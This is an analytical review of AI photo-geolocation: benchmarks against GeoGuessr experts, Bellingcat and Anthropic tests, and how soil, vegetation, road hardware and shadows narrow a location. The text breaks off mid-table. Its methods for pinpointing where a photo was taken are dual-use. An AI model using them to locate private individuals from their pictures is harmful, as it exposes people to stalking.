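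Haas and colleagues then challenged one of the world's leading professionals to six games, and PIGEON won them all. If the two were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result rules out a chance of winning below about 61 percent per game. This is good evidence about one player and one form of the game, but weaker evidence about holiday photographs, because PIGEON had trained on GeoGuessr's own locations and may have learned signs of Google's cameras.

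General-purpose models took longer to reach this level. Patterson, whose rating was just short of the Champion Division, played five rounds against o3. According to Willison, o3 was closer in only two of them but narrowly won on points. Five rounds are far too few to show which of them is better. If a model is closer than a player on 60 percent of photographs in the long run, a tester needs about 200 photographs to have a good chance of showing that the model is better.

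Patterson's pictures were also easy. Alexander, who had no training, tried the same set and often came within 10 to 50 miles of the correct location. About half the pictures contained a sign with a place name, including one that read "Bienvenidos a Puerto Parra". Once everyone knows the town, the winner is whoever clicks closest to the exact spot. A few other people who tried the set beat o3.

In November 2026, Mao and colleagues held 23 models to a much higher standard, using 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. Single guesses with those scores would be off by 207 km and 70 km, respectively. The rounds had been broadcast, so the models might have learned some of the answers in training, but 19 of the 23 did better on 80 locations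 that the researchers had picked themselves.

Opus 4.8 came closer to the finalists when it could look around but not move, scoring 4,646, equivalent to an error of about 110 km. The finalists scored 124 points more, a difference that could be due to chance because the standard error of the model's main result is about as large (128 points). The human score also takes the better of two guesses in every round, so it is probably higher than either finalist would get alone. However, 4,646 was the best score from several set-ups that Mao and colleagues tried with this model, and picking the best one afterwards favours the model. Together, these results suggest that Opus 4.8 may be about as good as a single finalist at locating a panorama, but it has not beaten one. The benchmark did not include newer models such as Gemini 4.

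### What o3 made of private photographs

Alexander ran his test in response to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had reported that o3 correctly identified the beach in a photograph as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some commenters suspected that the model had cheated. Alexander used Piper's long prompt, which she said improved the results considerably; Patterson had not used it. Alexander also mirrored every picture to make it harder to match with Street View. Mirroring reverses writing and the side of the road people drive on, so if anything it made the task harder.

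| Photograph | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain, from Street View | Texas–New Mexico border | The right plain, about 180 km off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Trail near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
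| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| Alexander's old house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The house is the most informative miss because its photo showed far more detail than the one of the plain. o3 put about 70 percent probability on the Minneapolis area and only 10 percent on Michigan or Ontario. Alexander looked up the street o3 had named and found that it closely resembled his old one. The Mekong was o3's fourth guess for the river. When Alexander added that the picture was from 2008, o3 made the Mekong its first guess but chose the wrong stretch.

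The Nepal result drew an objection that also applies to many other impressive guesses. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader argued that anyone shown a flag among high, bare rocks beside a path would think of Everest, and that Everest Base Camp is only about 3 km from Gorak Shep. If so, the model relied mostly on what sort of person takes such pictures and where they go, and little on the rocks. Alexander replied that o3 had named the trail in its reasoning, not just the camp. He then tried equally vague pictures of other mountains. o3 identified Mount Fuji but placed Mount Olympus in the American Midwest. When he gave it the full photograph of Olympus, the correct mountain was its third guess.

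Readers who repeated the experiment had mixed results. One found that o3 located a French town square exactly, after 15 minutes, but placed a mountain scene from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado. Another tried unpublished pictures of Siberian streets, and o3 sometimes got the country wrong when there was no Russian writing or flag. The most systematic reader, who wrote as Disordered Fermion, tested ten photographs, each in a separate session. Four guesses were within about 3 km, and the other six were between 230 and 10,500 km off. The median error was about 255 km, but o3 rarely missed by close to that distance, and no guess was between 3 and 230 km off.

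### 6,000 photographs and a borrowed baseline

The strongest claim for AI on ordinary photographs comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The company tested how much its models could help someone find a person from their pictures. It took 6,000 photographs with precise location tags from YFCC100M, a large public collection of Flickr images. It spread them over the continents and removed images that nobody could locate, such as vector art and extreme close-ups. The models received one still image at a time, without metadata, image search or other tools.

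Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it borrowed the medians from PIGEON's duels. The table combines the two.

| Model or group | Photographs | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Flickr | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Mythos 5 | Flickr | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| Champion Division | Street View | 151 | – |
| Master Division | Street View | 174 | – |
| Opus 5 | Flickr | 181 | 18.0 |
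| Sonnet 5 | Flickr | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Flickr | 385 | 16.7 |
| Gold Division | Street View | 1,714 | – |

On this basis Anthropic wrote that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Differences in median error can overstate the gap between models at close range. Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but its share of guesses within 1 km is only 1.3 times as high. Although Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have the same median error, Kimi K3 guesses within about 1 km far more often.

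The Flickr photographs are old and public, so many of them may have been in the models' training data. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on photographs from after the models' knowledge cutoff and found a similar distribution of errors, though it gave no figures. This makes it unlikely that the main result came from memorizing individual pictures. The models may still have relied on memorized places, since new photographs often show landmarks that also appear in older ones.

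The human baseline is harder to accept, because it comes from a different task. Some of the differences favor the players, who could pan and move and have trained on roads. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten cited the well-known player Trevor Rainbolt as proof of human skill, Alexander looked at Rainbolt's methods, many of which rely on bollards, utility poles and the car that Google used. Experts would probably do worse with a photo of a hillside with no road in sight.

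Other differences make the models look better. GeoGuessr duels get harder with every round, and Haas and colleagues say this is why PIGEON's error was higher there than on randomly chosen locations. The players' errors must have been higher for the same reason, and the players also had limited time. Flickr users also photograph more landmarks than Google's cars do. PIGEOTTO, the version of PIGEON for single photographs, placed 10.4 percent of one Flickr test set within 1 km but only 40.6 percent within 200 km. For PIGEON on Street View locations, the figures were 5.4 percent and 78.3 percent. The two models had different training and saw different numbers of views, but the results suggest that Flickr has more pictures that are easy to locate and also more that are nearly impossible. Anthropic had filtered out some of the nearly impossible ones.

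It isn't possible to tell whether all this favors the model or the players. Showing a few hundred of the same stills to expert players would resolve this. Such players do take part in research. *GeoRC* (2026), a study of how experts explain their guesses, recruited three Champion-tier players, including the reigning world champion, Radu Casapu.

The test also does not separate overlooked cues from obvious ones. In Anthropic's own example, the photograph shows a pub called the Stag's Head, with a sign that anyone could read. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town because of its greater knowledge of pubs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand and guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

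### Tests on unpublished photographs

Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often locate photographs, responded to Anthropic's claim with its own test. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave a range of models 52 photographs that had never appeared online and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in an earlier round, in August 2025, Bellingcat dropped five of its 25 photographs because it had published them in an article two months before.

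The GeoGuessr score barely separates close guesses, so Postma and Ramalho added their own second measure, the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards every tenfold reduction in error equally. Cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. On the GeoGuessr score, the first improvement is worth 15 points and the second 1,258.

The best performers were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km, and the top ones placed more than half within 25 km, so their median error was below 25 km. These results agree quite well with Anthropic's figures. Ten out of 52 is 19 percent, and with so few photographs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 32 percent, which includes Mythos Preview's 23.7 percent. Since these photographs were new to the internet,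 the agreement is further evidence that the models do not depend on having seen the exact picture before.

Postma and Ramalho conclude that humans remain necessary. Under some conditions, the best models narrowed down a location faster than a person could, but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot, which is what an investigator has to publish. No people took the test, so it can't show how many of the 52 photographs an expert would have placed within 1 km, or how quickly.

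Fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 published a newer and much smaller test on 21 November 2026. They took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, removed the coordinates and gave them to six AI tools. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km. They compared this with 151 km for GeoGuessr champions, but ChatGPT could search the web and the champions couldn't. With ten photographs, the median also depends only on the fifth and sixth best guesses. ChatGPT placed six within 1 km and seven within 25 km, so two more bad misses would have raised the median a lot.

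GeoSeer and the Chinese assistant Doubao had higher total scores than ChatGPT because they made fewer very large errors, although they were less precise on most pictures. GeoSeer's operator advertises that it places 67 percent of the photographs in IM2GPS3k, a public test set, within 1 km of their true location, over three times the share of the best research system. On the ten private photographs, GeoSeer was much worse than ChatGPT at getting close to the true location. The public test set may have leaked into GeoSeer's data, but ten photographs are too few to tell.

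The fact-checkers also ranked the pictures by difficulty beforehand. They rated as easiest a Los Angeles street with a bus-stop sign and a landmark building, but it came only seventh in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. A Spanish picture they rated as middling in difficulty came first, with every tool's guess within 1 km of the correct location.

### Whether models do best in much-photographed places

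Disordered Fermion noticed that o3 did well at tourist destinations, and Alexander thought this was the best rule of thumb in the comments. It fits his own results, since many tourists photograph the Everest trail and few photograph a suburb in Michigan. If the rule holds, a model's most impressive guesses may depend more on how many pictures of a place were in its training data than on its ability to identify the place from soil and grass.

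Some of the errors support it, because the models chose a better-known place over an obscure one. GIJN reports that in Bellingcat's first round, in June 2025, many models mistook a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, for the one in the seaside town of Scheveningen. The Scheveningen wheel stands on a pier, not behind the dunes. The wrong Stag's Head also fits, as does the guess of Colorado for a photograph of Kyrgyzstan. The reader who reported that mistake guessed that the training data might hold a hundred times as many pictures of Colorado's mountains. If a model starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of Colorado, it needs twelve independent cues, each 1.5 times as likely in Kyrgyzstan, before Kyrgyzstan becomes the more probable answer.

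Accuracy also varied from place to place in larger studies. Li and colleagues tested ten VLMs, which did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data, and better in California than in much of the United States. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of 13 VLMs, scores were up to 42.7 percent higher in some areas than in others. Haas and colleagues divided PIGEON's test locations into fifths by population density. The median error was below 10 km in the densest fifth and 44 km overall.

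But places with many photographs also tend to contain more visual clues. A city street has signs, shopfronts and unusual buildings, so it would be easier to locate even if the model had seen the same number of pictures from everywhere. Li and colleagues concluded that models succeed with urban scenes and recognisable landmarks, but they took these labels from the models' own answers. A model that recognises a place is more likely to report a landmark there, so the landmark label may partly be a result of success rather than its cause.

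There are also counterexamples. In Disordered Fermion's own list, o3 placed New Jersey's Six Flags amusement park in Southern California and mistook the resort town of Gatlinburg, Tennessee, for Atlanta. Yet o3 correctly identified the plain on the Texas–New Mexico border, which few tourists photograph. Mao and colleagues picked 80 locations themselves, none with a famous landmark in the opening view. Opus 4.8 still averaged 4,550 points on them, equivalent to an error of 141 km.

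These results are consistent with each other if a place's popularity matters mainly for identifying exact locations. A model can name a trail or a resort only if that place appears in its data. It can identify a region by combining general cues, although it will still favour regions that appear more often in its data. None of these studies tested this directly. A test could compare similar scenes that people photograph at different rates, such as two neighbouring beaches, one with ten thousand pictures on Flickr and the other with ten. Anthropic could also sort its 6,000 results by the number of other YFCC100M photographs taken nearby.

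### Where "superhuman" is justified

In tests against experts, a model has outperformed players at one task, which is placing Street View scenes from all over the world under a time limit when the main aim is to avoid large errors. PIGEON did this better than Champion Division players, even though it had a poorer view than they did. Researchers have not yet shown that general-purpose VLMs can do the same. The best one in Mao and colleagues' test came close to World Cup finalists but did not beat them.

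For ordinary outdoor photographs, the best models almost certainly beat most people. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers who were beginners or intermediate players had average errors between 1,720 and 3,751 km on Street View scenes. The best models probably also beat experts on median error, since experts specialise in roads and no one can learn every country's hillsides equally well, but confirming this would require testing both on the same photographs. A model could beat experts using only cues that people can see, if it had a much wider knowledge of places.

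The evidence does not justify calling models "superhuman" at finding the exact spot. Mythos Preview missed by more than 1 km on 76 percent of Anthropic's photographs, and no study has measured how often a skilled investigator with maps, satellite images and an afternoon to work would do better. The only results here for indoor scenes and close-ups of grass or water are a handful of o3's guesses from 2025, most of which were wrong.

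## What soil, rock, plants, roads and sunlight reveal

Visible cues are linked to places in different ways. Climate and drainage affect the colour of bare ground, national rules determine how road lines look, and the height of the sun depends on latitude, date and time of day. Many of the examples below come from the expert players in *GeoRC*, who cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture.

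### Soil

Organic matter makes soil dark brown or black, iron makes it red, yellow or orange, and mineral grains are typically grey (Vasilas, 2016, *Describing Soil Color for Hydric Soils Determinations*). Of these, iron has the closest connection to climate. According to *Fe-oxide mineralogy of the Jiujiang red earth sediments*, a study of soils in southern China, cooler and wetter conditions favour goethite, an iron oxide that turns soil yellow-brown, while warmer and drier conditions favour hematite, which turns it red. Fine-grained hematite also hides the yellow of goethite, so a soil that contains both can look red.

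Soil colour also depends on drainage. According to Victorian Resources Online, an Australian soil reference, iron forms red oxides in dry or well-drained soil and a yellow oxide in soil with average moisture. Waterlogged soil tends to be grey. A hill can therefore have red soil at the top and yellow or grey soil at the bottom, under the same climate.

Soil scientists sort the world's soils into twelve orders. A photograph of a field or a roadside bank can suggest some of them. The shares of land in this table come from the Soil Science Society of America's *Further reading about soil types*.

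| Soil order | What a photograph may show | Where it forms | Share of glacier-free land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxisols | Deep soil without clear layers, often red | Old, gently sloping land in the tropics and subtropics | 8% |
| Mollisols | Dark surface soil | Prairie and other grassland | 7% |
| Spodosols | An ashy grey layer above a rusty or coffee-coloured one | Sandy ground under conifers in humid regions | 4% |
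| Vertisols | Clay with wide cracks when dry | Places where the parent material yields swelling clay | 2% |

Even when a soil type is identified with confidence, the photograph could still come from a large area. Oxisols cover an area larger than Canada. *Soil Color* notes that the black topsoil of the Argentine pampas also occurs on the prairies of the United States. Inceptisols and Entisols together cover a third of the world's land and have no single distinctive look.

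Soil is more useful within a large country, where road lines may look the same everywhere. Rainfall decreases from east to west across the southern United States, and the soils change with it. Oklahoma State University's *Global Scale* describes a sequence from Ultisols in the south-east through dark Mollisols to desert Aridisols in the south-west. According to the instructions for the GeoRC players, dark red-orange soil suggests Western Australia, although it sometimes occurs elsewhere in the country.

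Soil brightness is a less reliable cue than hue. In satellite images, the quartz-rich Sahara is the brightest of the regions compared in *Bare Earth's Surface Spectra as a Proxy for Soil Resource Monitoring*, and clay soils are much darker. But rain darkens any soil. In *Correlations between chromaticity parameters and shear strength of granite residual soil*, raising one soil's water content from 5 to 15 percent lowered its lightness from 62 to 51 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). More iron made the soil redder but had no significant effect on lightness. A camera's automatic colour correction can also shift the hue, so a single photograph gives only a rough reading of brightness or hue.

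*Remote sensing of the Earth's soil color in space and time* (2023) presents a world map of soil colour at a resolution of 30 metres, made from 35 years of satellite images. Researchers can use the map to check a model's guess. If a model places a photograph of red soil in a district where the map shows none, the soil probably did not lead it there.

### Rock and landform

Rock type alone does very little to narrow down where a photograph was taken. Sedimentary rocks cover almost two thirds of the land, and limestone and similar rocks occur across about 15 percent of the ice-free land and 22 percent of Europe. The shape of the rock adds some information. Rain dissolves limestone, which often leaves sinkholes and dry valleys, and in the wet tropics can leave steep-sided towers. Granite tends to weather into rounded boulders, while basalt lava can form dark cliffs of upright columns.

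In one GeoRC scene, GPT-5 mentioned a wall of limestone-like rocks and rough ground that resembled karst, a landscape formed when rock dissolves. It guessed the central Philippines, but the picture came from Indonesia, which also has plenty of limestone.

The shape of a particular ridge can narrow down the location much further. One expert placed a scene in Argentina, probably in the Córdoba Mountains, then compared the angles of the ridge and the road with a map and found that Provincial Route 1 in San Luis fitted well. This method requires a compass, which GeoGuessr provides but most photographs lack.

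### Native and planted vegetation

Plants are good evidence of climate because each species tolerates a limited range of cold and drought. They can also indicate the continent, since oceans and deserts kept many species from spreading. The Paraná pine, a tall conifer with a flat, umbrella-like crown, grows wild mainly in southern Brazil and nearby parts of Argentina and Paraguay.

However, people have moved many of the most conspicuous plants. Eucalyptus trees are native mainly to Australia, but foresters have planted them on a large scale in Spain, Portugal, Brazil and South Africa. This may help explain why ChatGPT 5 placed the South African electricity pole in South Australia, since it listed gum trees, which are eucalypts, among its clues. Bananas and cassava, which GPT-5 also cited for the Indonesian scene, grow throughout the humid tropics.

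A planted species can still help locate a photograph if the viewer knows where people planted it. Eucalyptus in Europe points to a few regions, including northern Portugal and Galicia in north-western Spain. A person who knows only that eucalyptus is Australian would guess worse than someone who does not recognise the tree, because they may place the photograph in Australia.

### Road lines, bollards and poles

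Drivers need to understand a road at a glance, so governments standardise what they paint on it. Norway's road authority requires uniform marking nationwide, and its standard, Vegdirektoratet's *Håndbok N302 Vegoppmerking* (2015), is binding on all public roads. Jernbanedirektoratet's *Vegoppmerking N302* (2025), a set of slides on the standard, explains that yellow paint marks the line between opposing traffic. Sweden uses white paint for the same line.

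Road edge lines also differ between countries. In one GeoRC scene, an expert first saw snow poles, which suggested a Nordic country, and then barely visible long dashes along the outside of the road. The expert said these were found only in Norway, since Sweden's edge dashes are short. Sweden's rule, Transportstyrelsen's *M2 Kantlinje*, specifies gaps twice as long as the dashes. This ratio is easier to judge from a photograph than the length of a dash, because perspective shrinks a distant dash and the gap next to it by about the same factor.

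Such a cue can identify the country without narrowing the location further. In Norway, the same rules apply in Oslo and at the North Cape, more than 1,000 km away.

Other objects vary for similar reasons. A road agency or power company tends to buy one design in large numbers and use it throughout its territory. The GeoRC players relied on many such designs:

| What the expert saw | What it suggested |
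|---|---|
| Yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge | Panama |
| Square concrete poles with diagonal supports and three tall, asymmetrical insulators | Central regions of Brazil |
| Concrete road, and poles with a single insulator | The Philippines |
| Short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap | Austria and the former Yugoslav countries |

The design of the Brazilian poles is common only in part of the country, so it narrows down the location more than road lines used nationwide. In the same scene, the expert also noted double yellow centre lines, white kerbs and a distant sign with a black back, all typical of Brazil.

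Neighbouring countries often have similar roadside designs, which can mislead anyone who knows only one country's. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a white roadside post with a tall orange reflector as the German standard and guessed Germany, but the picture was from Czechia. In the answers that Li and colleagues collected, most models favoured words such as "sign", "street" and "road" when writing about their guesses.

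### Buildings

Builders respond to climate, local materials and custom, so roofs and walls give some clues to the local weather and rock. Steep roofs shed snow, and walls of local stone can match nearby cliffs. Fashion and building codes add differences that do follow borders. But the GeoRC instructions warn against expecting too much detail from buildings. Thai architecture, for instance, varies so little within the country that a house there may give no reliable clue to its region.

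### Haze and sky colour

Air molecules scatter blue light about four times as strongly as red light, which makes a clear sky blue. Water droplets and dust, which are larger, scatter the colours more evenly, so humid or polluted air whitens the sky and distant hills. Desert dust can turn them yellow. A humid coast and a dry plateau therefore differ in haze on average, but one rainy day can reverse the difference.

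There is little evidence that sky colour influences models. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used a second language model to sort the cues in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning into 16 kinds, including sky, lighting and climate, but a mention of the sky does not show that it affected the guess. One of Llama 3.2's explanations cited a blue sky with white clouds as fitting the climate of Victoria, Australia, although such a sky would fit almost anywhere. A trained model could also use a small average difference in haze between places that nobody would mention.

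### How far the cues narrow the map

Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSpot*, tested models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and prominent text. They labelled each photograph with its main location cue. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, leaving out a small group of miscellaneous cues:

| Main cue | Photographs | Right climate zone (%) | Right country (%) | Within 200 km (%) |
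|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 355 | 72.7 | 79.2 | 47.0 |
| Road signs and language | 236 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 32.2 |
| Vehicles | 156 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 25.6 |
| Mountains or coast | 295 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 39.7 |
| Natural vegetation and habitat | 354 | 72.6 | 52.3 | 24.6 |

The model identified the climate about equally well in every group, but it was much worse at identifying the country in photographs labelled vegetation than in those labelled buildings. It was also worse at identifying the country in photographs of mountains and coasts than in photographs of signs, but apparently better at getting within 200 km. This makes sense, since a mountain range can cross a border and a particular kind of coast may extend only a short distance. However, the labels describe what the photographs show, not what the model used. Photographs of buildings also tend to come from cities, which models may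 locate well for other reasons.

Small objects seem to matter more when models locate a photograph more precisely. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models web search and 525 ordinary outdoor photographs. When Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km of the correct location, signs appeared in its reasoning in 69 percent of cases and small infrastructure in 66 percent. When it located a photograph only coarsely, plants and climate each appeared in 75 percent of cases.

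Shi and colleagues also removed clues from the pictures, which gives better evidence of what a model relies on than its written explanation does. The share of pictures that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km fell by more than a third, from 17.0 to 10.9 percent. The share within 200 km fell only from 66.9 to 63.1 percent, so the rest of the scene was still enough to find the region in most cases.

### Latitude from a shadow

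Sunlight is the one cue here that gives a number directly. Suppose a vertical pole 3 m tall casts a shadow 2 m long on level ground. The sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon, is

$$\theta = \arctan(3/2) = 56.3^\circ$$

At solar noon, when the sun is highest, and with the sun to the south, the latitude is

$$\varphi = 90^\circ - \theta + \delta$$

The solar declination δ is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on a given day. It is zero at the equinoxes, 23.4° at the June solstice and −23.4° at the December solstice. The same shadow therefore gives a latitude of 33.7° north at an equinox (close to Los Angeles), 57.1° north at the June solstice (close to Aberdeen) and 10.3° north at the December solstice (close to Caracas).

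Away from noon, the calculation also needs the hour angle *h*, which grows by 15° for every hour before or after solar noon:

$$\sin\theta = \sin\varphi \sin\delta + \cos\varphi \cos\delta \cos h$$

Solving this for the same pole, still with the sun towards the south, gives:

| Time from solar noon | December solstice | Equinox | June solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 10.3° N | 33.7° N | 57.1° N |
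| 1 hour | 6.9° N | 30.5° N | 55.2° N |
| 2 hours | 6.0° S | 16.1° N | 47.1° N |

At an equinox, if someone assumes a photograph was taken at noon when it was taken an hour earlier or later, their guess will be about 350 km too far north. If it was taken two hours from noon, the error is nearly 2,000 km. Mismeasuring a shadow also causes errors. Estimating a 2.3 m shadow as 2 m changes the calculated elevation of the sun by almost 4°, which shifts the location by about 420 km. Such mistakes are easy to make when the camera looks along the ground.

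Even if the date and hour are unknown, a shadow that shows the sun was 56.3° above the horizon rules out places beyond 57.1° north or south, where the sun never climbs that high. But the remaining zone contains 84 percent of the Earth's surface. Even when the date and hour are known and the latitude is accurate to 1°, the possible locations form a band around the whole globe. At 33.7° north, that band includes Los Angeles, Baghdad and Hiroshima.

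Wagen (2025), in *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 could estimate latitude from photographs, using screenshots so that the model could not read metadata. For three photographs, o3 gave correct latitude ranges of 40–45° north, 25–28° north and 34–36° south. For a fourth, a GeoGuessr scene from Phnom Penh, it gave 12–15° north, just above the true latitude of 11.5°. Wagen's own estimate from the shadows in that scene was 22° north, give or take 23°.

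Wagen estimates that assuming a photograph was taken at noon causes an error in latitude of 1–2° if it was taken within an hour or two of noon, and 7–10° if it was taken three hours from noon. The formula for the sun's height gives larger errors for much of the world. At 45° north on an equinox, the error is 1.9° one hour from noon, 7.2° at two hours and 15° at three. His figure for three hours is about right at 60° north. Shadow direction can correct for the hour, but only if the photograph has a compass bearing.

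The four results don't show that o3 used the sun. A model that recognises Phnom Penh from its streets can state the city's latitude without using shadows. Wagen inferred the method from o3's reasoning and from asking an AI model about it. Editing only the shadows in the photographs would directly test whether o3 relies on them.

The models that Wasi and colleagues tested probably recognised the kind of place and got the latitude from that, rather than mainly from shadows. Calculating latitude from shadows requires the local time and the season, and the models were often wrong about both. The best model, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed the latitude by only 3.0° on average but the local time by about four hours. Geography and geology graduates were worse on latitude (5.2°) but much better on time (1 hour 36 minutes). Night pictures account for some of the time errors, but even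 where the sun and shadows were the main clue to the time, GPT-5-mini came within an hour for only 23 percent of photographs. The best model got the season right 66 percent of the time, against 87 percent for the graduates. The main results include o4-mini but not o3, which could run the calculation in Python.

### What survives when the picture shrinks

Many of the experts' best cues are small, and a vision encoder may receive very little of them. The width of an object in pixels is

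$$p = \frac{W}{2\tan(\alpha/2)} \cdot \frac{s}{z}$$

where *W* is the width of the image in pixels, α the camera's horizontal field of view, *s* the width of the object and *z* its distance in front of the camera. Take a bollard 10 cm wide and 1 m tall, 20 m away, in a view 90° wide. In an image 2,880 pixels wide, it is 7 pixels wide and 72 tall. After shrinking to the 336 pixels that PIGEON's encoder accepts, it is less than one pixel wide and about 8 tall. The black cap that marks an Austrian bollard would cover roughly one pixel, blended with the grass behind it.

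The encoder then divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into one list of numbers. *Global Cross-Modal Geo-Localization* (2026) uses a version of CLIP as its baseline. That version has the same 336-pixel input and patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Dividing the picture doesn't blur it, but a small object shares its list with everything else in its patch. Whether the later layers preserve information about the object depends on training.

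Colour spread over the frame survives shrinking much better. Bare soil that fills a fifth of the picture still covers about 22,600 pixels and 115 patches afterwards, and shrinking by averaging barely changes its mean colour. Texture survives only if each repeat of the pattern spans at least two pixels of the small picture, or about 17 of the original, so clumps of grass may remain visible when individual blades are lost.

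The layout of a scene survives for the same reason, and it may matter more than colour. *Global Cross-Modal Geo-Localization* matched written descriptions of streets to satellite images, and removing the words for roads and layout reduced accuracy more than removing those for colour or texture.

GeoRC includes a small test of how image resolution affects the open model Gemma 3. For one rural scene, the model guessed North Dakota at 2,880 by 1,546 pixels and Kharkiv, in Ukraine, at 256 by 256. For another, it guessed Vermont at full size, citing a stop sign of standard US design, and the Cotswolds in England at the small size, citing a red bollard. People could still make out the power lines and road signs in the small versions. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they fit a wider pattern in the study, in which the models mostly cited large things and failed to mention the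 Panamanian bridge stripes, the Nordic snow poles and the dashes on the road.

PIGEON could still use a pole close to the camera, but it mostly couldn't use distant road hardware. Soil, plants, road surfaces and the general look of buildings therefore probably contributed more to its accuracy than they do to a human expert's.

### One scene, from hemisphere to region

Georgia Tech describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, located a picture of a road. A distant house with white walls and a red hipped roof, which slopes down on all four sides, suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, as is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

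The table adds a step for identifying the hemisphere, which GeoRC's experts sometimes did from the compass. This step would help here because red roofs, white walls and eucalyptus also occur together in South America. The last column is a judgement about what most people would notice, not a test result.

| Cue | What remains | An untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows pointing north around midday | The northern hemisphere and part of the tropics south of the equator | Sees the shadows but would rarely use them |
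| Red hipped roof, white walls | Spain and Portugal | Notices the house and may think of southern Europe |
| Eucalyptus | Galicia and northern Portugal | Sees trees, misses the species |
| Flat, wide signposts | Galicia | Almost certainly misses it |

Casapu says he usually starts with infrastructure to find the country, then uses plants, landscape and architecture to narrow down the location. Here he used the roof and the trees first, which left two possible countries, and then used the signposts to choose between them. Someone who did not know about the signposts would have had to choose between Galicia and northern Portugal by luck or by a general impression of the scene.

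Galicia covers about 30,000 square kilometres, so a guess near its centre would typically be about 70 km off. A player would need a more local clue to get much closer, such as a road number, a place name or a ridge that matches the map.

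## Checking the reasons a model gives for its guess

A vision-language model can give reasons for choosing a place, and these are the obvious first thing to check. An investigator needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what produced the prediction. The reasons can be right about both the picture and the geography without being faithful, because the model may have reached its answer some other way.

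o3's account of Kelsey Piper's beach photograph shows the difficulty. It listed tan sand, medium surf, a few low dunes, a kite with an American-style design and an overcast winter sky, and added that "Sand hue and grain size match many California state-park beaches". All of this may be true of the picture. But if many beaches match, the list doesn't explain how o3 picked the right one. In his post for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the explanation "isn't very good".

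He had a similar complaint about the plain on the Texas–New Mexico border. o3 seemed to jump to the Llano Estacado, the tableland that includes the spot, although there must be other featureless plains without red or black soil. When he asked how it had arrived at an elevation of 1,000 to 1,300 m, o3 cited, by his summary, the type of grass, the colour of the sky and the scarcity of truly flat plains. But a model that had already recognised the Llano Estacado could have recalled its elevation, just as one that recognises Phnom Penh can state the city's latitude.

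Alexander found the results somewhat calming because o3 seemed to use cues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colours of sky and water. But his evidence for this was largely o3's own explanations. If those are unreliable, o3 may have used other cues and then written about grass and sky because such explanations usually include them.

One of his results does support o3's stated reasons. The model ranked the Mekong low as a match for the brown river water because, it wrote, upstream dams now trap silt and have turned the lower river from brown to aquamarine. When it was given the picture's date, 2008, it moved the Mekong to first place, which should not have happened if the silt had played no part in the ranking. But this was a single rerun, and o3 might have ranked the rivers differently on a second try anyway.

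### Comparing models' reasons with experts'

The most thorough study of these explanations is *GeoRC*, which collected 800 reasoning chains for 500 GeoGuessr scenes. Three Champion-level players each wrote chains for the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. They were told to follow their actual thought process, describe each feature well enough for a non-expert to find it, say where in the world it occurs, and admit when a clue was weak.

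To score a model's chain, a small language model acting as judge compares each of its statements with the whole expert chain and gives a similarity from 0 to 100. The average is the precision, *P*. The judge then compares each of the expert's statements with the model's chain, and that average is the recall, *R*. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an expert makes three points and a model makes four statements, two of which restate the expert's points. Precision is 50% (two of four), recall is 67% (two of three) and F1 is 57%. A statement gets no credit for naming the right country, or if no point in the other chain of reasoning concerns the same kind of evidence.

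The players also graded 225 chains by hand, and no player graded a chain against one of their own. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.69 and typically differed by about 12 points on a single chain. The differences averaged roughly zero, so the judge is much better at comparing averages over hundreds of scenes than at grading one explanation. The researchers also tried a judge that could see the photograph, hoping it would catch invented details, but its correlation with the human grades was only 0.50. They therefore published scores from a judge that does not see the photograph.

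| Source of the reasons | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
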